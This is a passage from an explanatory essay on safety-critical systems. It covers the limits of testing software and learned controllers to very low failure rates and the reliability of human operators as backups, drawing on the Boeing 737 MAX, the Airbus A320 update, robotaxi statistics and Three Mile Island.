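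An earlier edition of ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) set the same limit, and both editions allow for a stronger claim if software engineering improves. The limit stayed the same for fifteen years. A consortium that reviewed 52 documents for ONR and held workshops in 2022 concluded that no single method was enough to estimate software reliability accurately. It also found that other high-risk industries typically did not have more advanced methods.

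Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, makes a useful argument against abandoning quantification altogether. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards therefore tend not to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. British nuclear practice largely avoids this mistake by encouraging measurement up to the limit and relying on other systems beyond it.

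### How airliners meet a target nobody can test

Airliners depend on software for flight control, and regulators approve them against a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this figure excludes software faults. Approval therefore does not show that such reliability can be demonstrated for software. The review for ONR cites an American nuclear study, which found that the FAA concentrates on how developers produced and documented the software and does not evaluate risk from the delivered program itself.

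Software at development assurance level A has therefore gone through a demanding process, but nobody has measured its failure rate at one in a billion hours. Airliners' good safety record is evidence that the process works well, especially in combination with redundant computers and trained pilots. It is weaker evidence about any particular program, and even weaker evidence about what would happen without the pilots.

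A software update can quickly weaken a long record of reliability, as happened with the Airbus A320 family. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring several passengers. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA ordered airlines to correct the affected aircraft before flying them again, and about 6,000 aircraft worldwide potentially needed the work. For most, the fix was to restore an earlier version of the software in a computer that controls pitch and roll, but some older aircraft needed new hardware.

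The A320 had been in airline service since 1988, but most of that experience was with earlier software. The remedy suggests that the newer version was more vulnerable to radiation. If 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 1.5 million hours in a month. A month without a failure after an update would support a failure rate of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take 167 years without a failure or a software change.

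The older version was useful because airlines could return to it within hours. Keeping a proven version available is another kind of conventional backup, although it cannot help an aircraft already in the air when the fault appears.

### What is harder with learned controllers

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) is a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF. It lists a learned system's dependence on training data among the significant differences that affect certification.

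The first difficulty is that a controller may meet inputs unlike those in its training. Every calculation based on the testing rule assumes that the tests resemble later use. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once per million hours in dry weather and once per hundred hours in snow. If snow makes up one test hour in 1,000, the overall rate is:

(0.999 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.001 × 10⁻²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

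In a city where it snows for one hour in 20, the rate becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 45 times higher, with the same software. Conventional software also performs differently in different environments, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one and predict its reliability in another. The problem is worse for learned controllers because engineers can seldom tell from reading the program which conditions will cause trouble.

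Another difficulty is that some tasks have no exact specification. An engineer can check whether a program closes a valve whenever the pressure exceeds a stated limit. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for recognising a pedestrian from the brightness of several million pixels, which is why developers use machine learning for this task. Without such a rule, engineers have no complete specification to verify the controller against, and even counting its failures requires a person or another system to decide what the right answer was.

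Retraining can also make earlier evidence out of date, as it would for a learned controller built to aviation's level C. Fixing a conventional program may involve changing a few lines, and engineers can investigate what else those lines affect. Retraining a neural network can change its response to inputs unrelated to the original error.

Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service, which they considered a reasonable first step. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for systems with learned components, including one for systems that change over time. Developers who use that template have to justify each change, show that they made and deployed it correctly, and answer specific reasons for doubt, such as gaps in testing. The template helps them see what they still need to prove, but they have to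 find the evidence themselves.

### Estimating the reliability of a learned component

Some researchers think that a better method can recover part of what testing alone cannot provide. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed one for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "pedestrian" and "road sign". Their method has four main steps:

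1. Engineers divide the possible inputs into small regions.
2. They estimate how often the component will meet inputs from each region in service.
3. They estimate what share of the inputs in each region it would misclassify, including slightly altered versions of familiar inputs.
4. They multiply the two figures for each region and add up the results.

The snow calculation is a simple version of this method with two regions. Engineers can use the method to see where most of the risk comes from and to update the estimate when the conditions of use change, without repeating every test. In the example, snow causes about 90% of the dangerous errors but makes up only 0.1% of the test hours, so engineers would know to concentrate on it.

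Dong and colleagues tried the method on standard image collections, simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. It suits components that have finished training, so a retrained component would need a new assessment. The result also depends on how accurately engineers estimate what the component will meet in service. An unforeseen situation has no region of its own, and engineers can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible variations in a camera image.

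These limits make the method more useful for moderate claims than for very strong ones. An estimate that a component misclassifies one input in 1,000 could help a designer decide how good its backup must be. An estimate of one in a billion would depend heavily on the rarest inputs, which the engineers know least about.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian methods let engineers combine test results with evidence they already have, such as a proof or a careful inspection. Critics object that an assessor can choose an optimistic starting belief and get an optimistic answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and others developed, addresses this objection. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with it.

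Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a protection system has no faults that could ever make it fail. For the other 10%, the method considers every possible pfd and picks the one that gives the most pessimistic result. A very high pfd would probably have caused a failure during testing, and a very low one would do little harm, so the worst value is somewhere in between. If θ is the belief that the system never fails, n is the number of failure-free tests and q is the pfd it would have otherwise, the expected pfd after testing is:

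(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)ⁿ)

The worst value of q is usually close to 1/n. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the results are as follows.

| Belief before testing that the system never fails | Worst expected pfd after 1,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

An assessor who started by treating every pfd as equally likely would get about 10⁻³. The prior evidence therefore makes a large difference, even with pessimistic assumptions about the rest. These are expected values, so they can't be compared directly with the 95% confidence limits from the testing rule.

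The same calculation reduces the failure-free operation needed to show that a controller meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If an assessor is already 99% confident that the controller never fails, about 3.7 million failure-free hours would bring its expected failure rate down to that limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could fly those hours in a little over a year, but it would have to carry passengers while doing so.

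The result then depends on whether the 99% is justified. It might be for a short program with a mathematical proof that independent experts have checked. Nobody could reasonably start by believing that a learned controller will never misjudge a street scene. An assessor could start with a weaker belief, such as that the controller makes a dangerous error less than once in a million hours, but the method could not then support a final figure much better than that.

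Testing a whole system can also be impractical. Adelard's *Research papers* describes work by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) that derives a conservative limit on a complete system's probability of failure on demand from failure-free tests of its components. Such methods make better use of the available evidence and could save years of testing for a moderate target, but assessors still need strong evidence from sources other than tests to support a very strict target.

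### Beating human drivers

Some people think 10⁻⁹ is the wrong target for a machine that replaces a fallible person. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring a learned system to be at least as safe overall as the human or conventional system it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the present risk of surgery.

This target is much easier to test for cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 mph, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 270 times aviation's limit for a single catastrophic condition. They calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving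 day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take billions of miles.

Commercial robotaxi services have since collected miles much faster. By September 2025, the American company Waymo had published results from about 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It reported about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

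Injury crashes are common enough for a record of this size to be informative. Suppose human drivers would have had 25 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had three. If the robotaxis were no safer, the chance of so few crashes would be less than one in 10 million, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. A biased comparison is more plausible, since Waymo chooses where its cars operate and police records miss many minor human crashes. Serious crashes are harder to miss, so comparisons of them are more trustworthy.

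For deaths, however, even a perfect record over 127 million miles would be weak evidence. At the average that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in that distance and would have about a one-in-four chance of causing none. Waymo's cars have also been involved in fatal crashes that others caused. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. With so few deaths, counting or excluding one such crash can change the conclusion.

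Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, because many of the same errors cause both. But a rare fault could kill people without first causing a pattern of injuries, for example if a software update made every car in a fleet ignore the same kind of barrier. The 127 million miles also cover many versions of Waymo's software, so they are better evidence about how the company develops and operates its cars than about the latest software.

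A smaller company would need much longer to reach 275 million miles. Zoox's recalled fleet of 105 robotaxis would take 52 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 2,500, the most the exemption allows Zoox to deploy in a year, would take a little over two years at the same rate. A regulator that wants good evidence about deaths therefore has to let a company expand before that evidence exists, and use injuries and near misses to decide whether to let it continue.

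Being safer than human drivers is a sensible condition for allowing a driverless car on the road, but it doesn't show whether the car needs a backup, since even a car much safer than a human driver could benefit greatly from a simple automatic brake. Waymo's safety record is for a complete service with spare computers, backup braking and steering, and remote staff. The crash total doesn't show how many crashes those backups prevented, or how the main driving system would have performed without them.

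### Evidence that would settle the question

When a protection system faces a limited range of emergencies, engineers can already establish much of its reliability before use. Tens of thousands of realistic tests, together with good development records and independent checks, can support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. If that meets the whole plant's target, the system needs no backup to reach it. The main remaining dispute is whether the tests include the emergencies that will actually happen.

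No foreseeable amount of testing before service could confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a complex controller that runs continuously. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, described a sound demonstration of very high dependability before operation as "still impossible", and the amount of testing required has not changed since. People who believe that other evidence can make up for this limit on testing would need to show that such evidence has predicted reliability correctly in the past.

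Regulators could check an assessment method by comparing its earlier claims with what happened in service. Suppose assessors had used one method to claim fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for each of 50 controllers. If those controllers together ran for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, the method would have some support at that level. Several failures would show that its claims were too optimistic. The comparison is useful only if companies report all failures, the operating hours, and the software version in use.

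Companies could also use their existing backups to measure how often the main controller fails. Each time a backup takes over, engineers can investigate whether the main controller had really failed, so they don't have to wait for accidents. If a controller runs for 3 million hours without needing its backup, they can claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence. That might justify removing the backup from a warehouse robot that can stop safely. For an airliner with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would need 3 billion such hours on unchanged software.

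## How reliable people are as the backup

A backup doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as a controller that works alone. In the earlier example, a controller that failed once per million hours met aviation's limit with a backup that failed once in 1,000 demands. A human backup may fail more often than that. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries typically assume that an operator who has to notice a fault and respond to it will fail 1% to 10% of the time. Operators fail more often when time is short or the displays are confusing.

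### Human error in a reliability calculation

Human error probability is the number of errors people make at a task divided by the number of opportunities for error. When an operator serves as a backup, this figure is used as the operator's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose a plant's protection as a whole needs a pfd of 10⁻⁷, and its automatic system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. If the only backup is an operator with an error probability of 0.01, the two together fail on one demand in a million, which is ten times too often. They would fail more often still if whatever disabled the automatic system could also mislead the operator.

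One standard way to estimate the probability of operator error is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It starts with a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong and what to do, and 0.001 for action, such as pressing the right button. An operator who has to do both therefore fails about 1.1% of the time under ordinary conditions. The analyst then multiplies each base rate by factors for eight influences, including stress, training, procedures, display quality and available time, which has one of the largest effects.

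| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Probability of a diagnosis error |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | None (failure is certain) | 1 |
| About two-thirds of the usual time | 10 | 0.1 |
| The usual time | 1 | 0.01 |
| Up to twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| More than twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Several bad conditions together can push the simple product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, where N is the base rate and F is the product of the multipliers:

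error probability = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

If an operator has barely enough time (a multiplier of 10), is under high stress (2) and has a misleading display (50), F is 1,000 and the probability of a wrong diagnosis is about 91%. Under normal conditions, the probability would be 1%.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Boring and Blackman traced the multipliers and found that some came from an older method's tables and others from expert estimates. The NRC has since introduced IDHEAS-ECA, a method that divides a response into more parts. As the NRC describes it, the analyst considers separately whether people detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and coordinate with other teams. This better describes how a response might fail, but the analyst still has to judge how bad the conditions will be.

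### Credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants often use a simpler rule. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says engineers typically assume a probability of 0.1 that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action when needed. It allows a lower figure only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them. A probability of 0.1 is at the bottom of SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level.

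IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industry, is similarly cautious. It limits the credit for a plant's basic control system to a risk reduction of less than ten, and HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, counts operator actions as part of that system in its slides. HSL also complains that the standard gives little or no help with human factors. That makes the limit useful, because it stops an analyst from claiming a failure probability of 0.001 for an operator based on optimistic guesses.

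Even the credit of 0.1 depends on the alarm working. Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years, and an operator who hears the high-level alarm prevents nine overflows out of ten. The tank then overflows once a century. But suppose half of the control failures come from a faulty level sensor that also feeds the alarm. In those cases the alarm doesn't sound, so the operator does nothing, and the tank overflows about once in 18 years.

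People have one advantage over an automatic trip. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time*, a 2017 conference paper from a process-safety consultancy, points out that an operator can diagnose a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. This matters in a plant where restarting is expensive or dangerous, but an operator can also dismiss a real alarm as false.

### Time available and time required

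American nuclear plants can get credit for an operator's action if they show that the crew has time for it. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) describes how:

1. Engineers calculate how long the plant can wait before the action comes too late.
2. They break the action into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimate how long the whole sequence takes.
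3. They add a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake.
4. People who did not make the estimate check it, and crews then carry out the action in real time on a full simulator of the plant.

Suppose a crew has 40 minutes to complete an action, the estimated time needed is 12 minutes, and the worst single mistake would take eight minutes to correct. On the simulator, the crews' average time must be no more than 12 minutes, and each crew's time plus the eight-minute margin must be less than 40 minutes. If the crews cannot meet both limits, the NRC expects the designers to change their approach and consider automating the action.

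The guidance sets rules to keep plant owners from overstating what operators can do. An owner may count only the minimum crew the plant's licence requires, unless it shows that extra staff would arrive in time. The sequence of actions may rely only on alarms and controls that would survive the accident, and the estimate must include time for communicating and walking to equipment. The owner must also keep checking over the years that operators can still perform the action.

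A simulator test measures time better than reliability. If a plant has six crews and all six succeed, the testing rule from the previous section supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that fewer than about four in ten attempts would fail. Supporting the process industry's failure probability of 0.1 would take about 30 successes without a failure, and supporting SPAR-H's base rate for diagnosis would take about 300.

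When the operator is the backup for digital equipment, the manual controls also have to be independent of that equipment. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) suggests connecting them downstream of any equipment a digital failure could affect, so that the operator's command does not pass through the broken part.

American and British practice both use a figure of 30 minutes, but in different ways. The NRC looks more closely at an action if the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, so the action in the example, with a margin of 28 minutes, would get extra scrutiny but could still pass. Under Sizewell B's 30-minute rule, the safety calculation gives no credit for operator action in that time, although operators may still help. Some newer designs allow much more time. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to keep its core cool for 72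 hours after a design-basis accident without any operator action.

### The hardest tasks with the least practice

These methods treat the operator as someone who knows the plant and is ready to act. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes this less likely. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify, and leave the rest to people. The operator of a highly automated plant therefore faces problems that are rare and that the designers could not solve.

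*Three laws good*, a more recent paper by Cook, Simpson and colleagues, explains why cost pushes designers in this direction. A vehicle's control software is easiest to verify when every control surface works, and each extra surface that might fail multiplies the combinations to check. With ten surfaces, there are ten ways to lose one, 45 ways to lose two and 120 ways to lose three. Handing control to a person after the second failure saves the developer a great deal of testing, but it gives the person a damaged vehicle that nobody has studied. Cook and colleagues, who work for BAE Systems, argue from experience and present no new measurements.

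Bainbridge described several ways in which the operator becomes less able to help:

- Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After years of monitoring, the first may perform like the second.
- Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people learn it properly only by using it. The first generation to supervise an automated plant may have run it by hand before, but their successors will not have done so.
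- An operator who has not been controlling the plant does not know its present state in detail. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in an emergency has no such time.
- People cannot watch for rare events for long. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person stops paying effective attention after about half an hour if very little happens.

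A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If a valve begins to leak, the controller may compensate by opening another valve, and the operator sees steady readings until the controller can compensate no further. The operator then has to take over suddenly, when the process is already in a bad state. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems ought to fail obviously and that the machine, as well as the operator, should monitor its controls for unusual movements.

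She reasoned mostly from older studies, but she also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. The operators may also have had a better reason than the managers realised, since running the process by hand kept them in practice. Experiments since then have tested much of her argument, with mixed results.

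### Taking over from automated driving

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 113 km/h. The car drove itself and repeatedly asked them to take control, with no emergency and no deadline. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, in which the car would have travelled about 800 metres.

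A designer who allowed only the median response time would give half of the drivers too little time. Averages conceal the slow responses, which matter most for safety. However, the drivers in this experiment had no reason to hurry, so their times show what they found comfortable and probably overstate what they would need in an emergency.

In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. The analysis confirmed that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent. They were also faster when the warning made a sound or vibrated, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they held a phone or tablet or were looking at something other than the road. Response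 times also varied more in groups with slower averages, so conditions that delay the typical driver delay the slowest drivers even more.

Studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals. A driver can grab the wheel within three seconds and still steer badly because he has not yet understood the traffic. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence of how fast people react, but much weaker evidence of how often they prevent a crash.

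UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires an automatic backup for drivers who are slow to take over. A car that asks its driver to take over must normally keep driving safely for at least ten seconds, and if the driver still has not responded, the car brings itself to a stop. The driver's response makes it easier to continue the journey, but safety does not depend on it.

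### Automation and lost skill

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation at the same task. At a low degree, the system might highlight useful information for the operator. At a higher degree it would recommend an action, and at the highest it would carry out the action. With more automation, people performed better and had less work to do while everything functioned, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

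The largest losses seemed to come when the system went from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. This supports Bainbridge and suggests that, if a designer intends to count on the operator in an emergency, automating the collection and display of information is safer than automating the choice of what to do. This compromise is less useful for a learned controller that acts many times a second, because nobody could make its choices by hand at that speed.

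The evidence on airline pilots' physical skills is more encouraging. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next step in the route, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

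Bainbridge may therefore have been too pessimistic about hand control, at least for people who learned it thoroughly before automation took over. She was more accurate about diagnosis, for which SPAR-H also gives the higher error rate. The study's sixteen pilots are too few to estimate how often a crew would fail. They had also all learned to fly before they came to depend on the automation, so the study cannot show how pilots trained with it from the start would perform.

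Doctors may become worse at finding growths in the bowel unaided after they start working with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients.

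If the AI caused the whole drop, then after only a few months doctors working alone were missing about a fifth of the cases they would previously have found. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the difference. Finding a growth on a screen also differs from steering an aircraft. The study is valuable because it measured professionals at their ordinary work, whereas most of the evidence on lost skill comes from simulators.

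### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst failure of an assumed human backup in recent aviation involved flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so at steep nose-up angles the pilot needed less force to pull the nose up further. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft feel more like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

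MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. It could move the tail by as much as 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilots moved it back with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor reading was still high, moved the tail again.

Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because the company expected pilots to recover. In line with long-standing FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. They could pull on the control column, use the electric trim, or turn two cutout switches that removed power from the trim motor. In 2020, a congressional investigation reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the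 result catastrophic.

The classification made a large difference to the design. The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but that rule did not prevent Boeing from relying on one sensor for a condition it classed as major. A major condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. If an unwanted activation occurred that often and a crew that failed to recover would crash, pilots could fail only once in 10,000 times without exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures:

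10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

SPAR-H's ordinary error rate of 1.1% is 110 times higher than that, even before any allowance for stress or lack of time.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157.

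The false reading also produced confusing warnings. On both flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The Lion Air crew had never read about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor failure, so the test pilots faced none of the other warnings. Boeing had treated MCAS failures and pilot errors as independent, but the sensor failure that triggered MCAS also made the pilots less reliable as its backup.

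On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the automatic trim from pushing the nose down by pulling back hard on the column, which operated a cutoff switch. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made it bypass the switch. Pulling back was still the natural response to a falling nose, but it no longer stopped the trim.

The cutout switches would have stopped MCAS, which is why some people blame the crews. When the same fault occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew used them, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin that told pilots how to respond to the symptoms, though it did not mention MCAS. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the hand wheel that moves the tail was extremely hard to turn.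 The crew eventually restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Better flying might well have saved both aircraft, but that does not justify the safety assessment's assumption that ordinary crews would succeed almost every time. Crews saved one flight out of three. If they really failed only once in 10,000 attempts, the probability of two or more failures in three attempts would be about three in 100 million.

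The FAA cleared the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and a pilot can always overcome its movement of the tail by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train for the failure in a simulator. Most of these changes make pilots' intervention easier or less often necessary, and only the training is meant to make them better at it.

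### How far training and displays can help

Defenders of human backups can reply that the MAX crews had poor information and no relevant training, and that people do much better with both. SPAR-H gives a rough idea of how much better. Excellent training, displays and procedures each halve the diagnosis error rate, and a well-run organisation multiplies it by 0.8. Together they reduce it tenfold:

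0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.001

That would be as good as the simple backup in many of the earlier examples, but the figure is calculated from partly estimated multipliers and assumes that the operator has enough time.

A test of methods like SPAR-H at the Halden research simulator in Norway provides direct evidence on displays. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each dealt with a leaking steam generator tube. In the standard version, one crew took longer than the 20 minutes allowed to identify and isolate the damaged generator. In a harder version, another fault hid the radiation readings that usually reveal the leak, and seven of the 14 crews exceeded a limit of 25 minutes. The crews had the same training and procedures in both versions, which suggests that a fault that hides information can make a reliable crew unreliable, and that giving operators the right information can matter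 as much as training them.

Training works best when the emergency resembles it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator. When the events were presented as they are in regular checks, the pilots responded correctly and consistently. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. If an airline always trains for the same emergencies in the same order, its checks may measure how well pilots remember the list.

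Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies and to include rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift. Wilmore prepared for Starliner in a similar way, and his hours of manual flying helped him with a combination of failures he had never rehearsed.

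All of this costs more as the automation improves. An operator who takes over only once in ten years needs a simulator for all the practice that daily takeovers would have provided. The owner of a very reliable system therefore has to pay for the most training, in a skill that operators will hardly ever use, and is likely to see cutting it as an obvious saving.

Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for a person to step in. Bainbridge accepted that these need a reliable automatic response, however much investment that takes. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

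### Measuring the human backup

Reliability claims for people are modest enough to test. An airline could support a claimed error probability below 0.01 with 300 successful responses in a row, whereas supporting the claim for an automated controller might take billions of hours of testing. Realistic trials of people are difficult because the failure has to be a surprise. Pilots expect something to go wrong when they enter a simulator, and after the first unannounced failure they expect another. Each person can therefore supply only one or two realistic trials, so researchers need many people.

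A large airline could measure how often pilots recover from automation failures during the simulator sessions they already attend. Instructors would add one unannounced automation failure after a long uneventful period, with all the misleading alarms the real fault would cause, and record whether the crew recovered in time. To find out whether practice helps, the airline could also randomly assign some crews to fly more of their routine flights by hand. If the extra practice halved the share of crews that failed to recover in time, from 10% to 5%, about 430 crews in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

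Carmakers could learn more from ordinary driving, because their vehicles may issue millions of takeover requests. They would need to publish how many drivers failed to respond, how long the slowest 1% took, what happened next, and how long each driver had gone without taking control. Regulators could then compare the results with the figure in the safety case. A failure rate of one in ten would support using the driver only as an extra safeguard, alongside an automatic stop that works without the driver. A rate of one in 1,000 among drivers who had not taken control for months would be strong evidence against Bainbridge's argument.

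## When an override does more harm than good

An operator who can correct a failing controller can also interfere with one that is working properly. If engineers keep improving the controller, the override eventually makes the system less safe overall, as with the passenger's brake pedal.

### The break-even point

The break-even point depends on the same four quantities as it did for the pedal, but each now applies to a demand, meaning an occasion when the controller has to act.

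- f is the probability that the controller fails.
- r is the share of those failures that the operator puts right.
- w is the probability that the operator mistakenly overrides a controller that is working.
- h is the share of mistaken overrides that cause harm.

The override improves safety if:

f × r > w × h

For an illustration with invented figures, suppose operators rescue 70% of failures, make a mistaken override once in 10,000 demands, and cause harm in one mistake out of ten. The break-even failure rate is then:

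f = (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per demand

If the controller fails once in 10,000 demands, the override prevents 70 accidents per million demands and causes 10. If the controller fails once in 100,000 demands, the override prevents 7 accidents per million demands and still causes 10.

At the break-even point, operators make ten mistaken overrides for every rescue. A manager who finds that ten out of eleven overrides were mistakes therefore can't conclude that the override should be removed. That decision depends on how many of the mistakes did harm, and how much. If a controller failure typically does ten times as much damage as a mistaken override, the break-even point falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

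Now suppose the engineers are unsure of f. They think there is a 99% chance that it is 10⁻⁵ and a 1% chance that it is 10⁻³. The average is:

(0.99 × 10⁻⁵) + (0.01 × 10⁻³) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

This is above the break-even point, so the override is worth keeping. There is a 99% chance that it makes the machine slightly less safe, but this is outweighed by the 1% chance that it prevents 700 accidents per million demands.

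Doubt of this kind may not last, because a controller that fails once in 1,000 demands would probably fail fairly soon. After about 850 demands without a failure, the chance that f is 10⁻³ would drop from 1% to about 0.4%, and the average f would fall to the break-even point. A designer could reasonably fit an override to a new controller and remove it later, if the early demands resemble later ones.

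The four quantities are not always independent, since a bad sensor can both cause a failure and lower r, as happened on the 737 MAX. Confusing displays also raise w.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows how much damage a mistaken override can do. A relief valve opened correctly when pressure in the cooling system rose, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core lost its covering of water and was severely damaged.

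*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that the emergency cooling pumps would have prevented the damage if the operators had left them alone, even with a valve stuck open.

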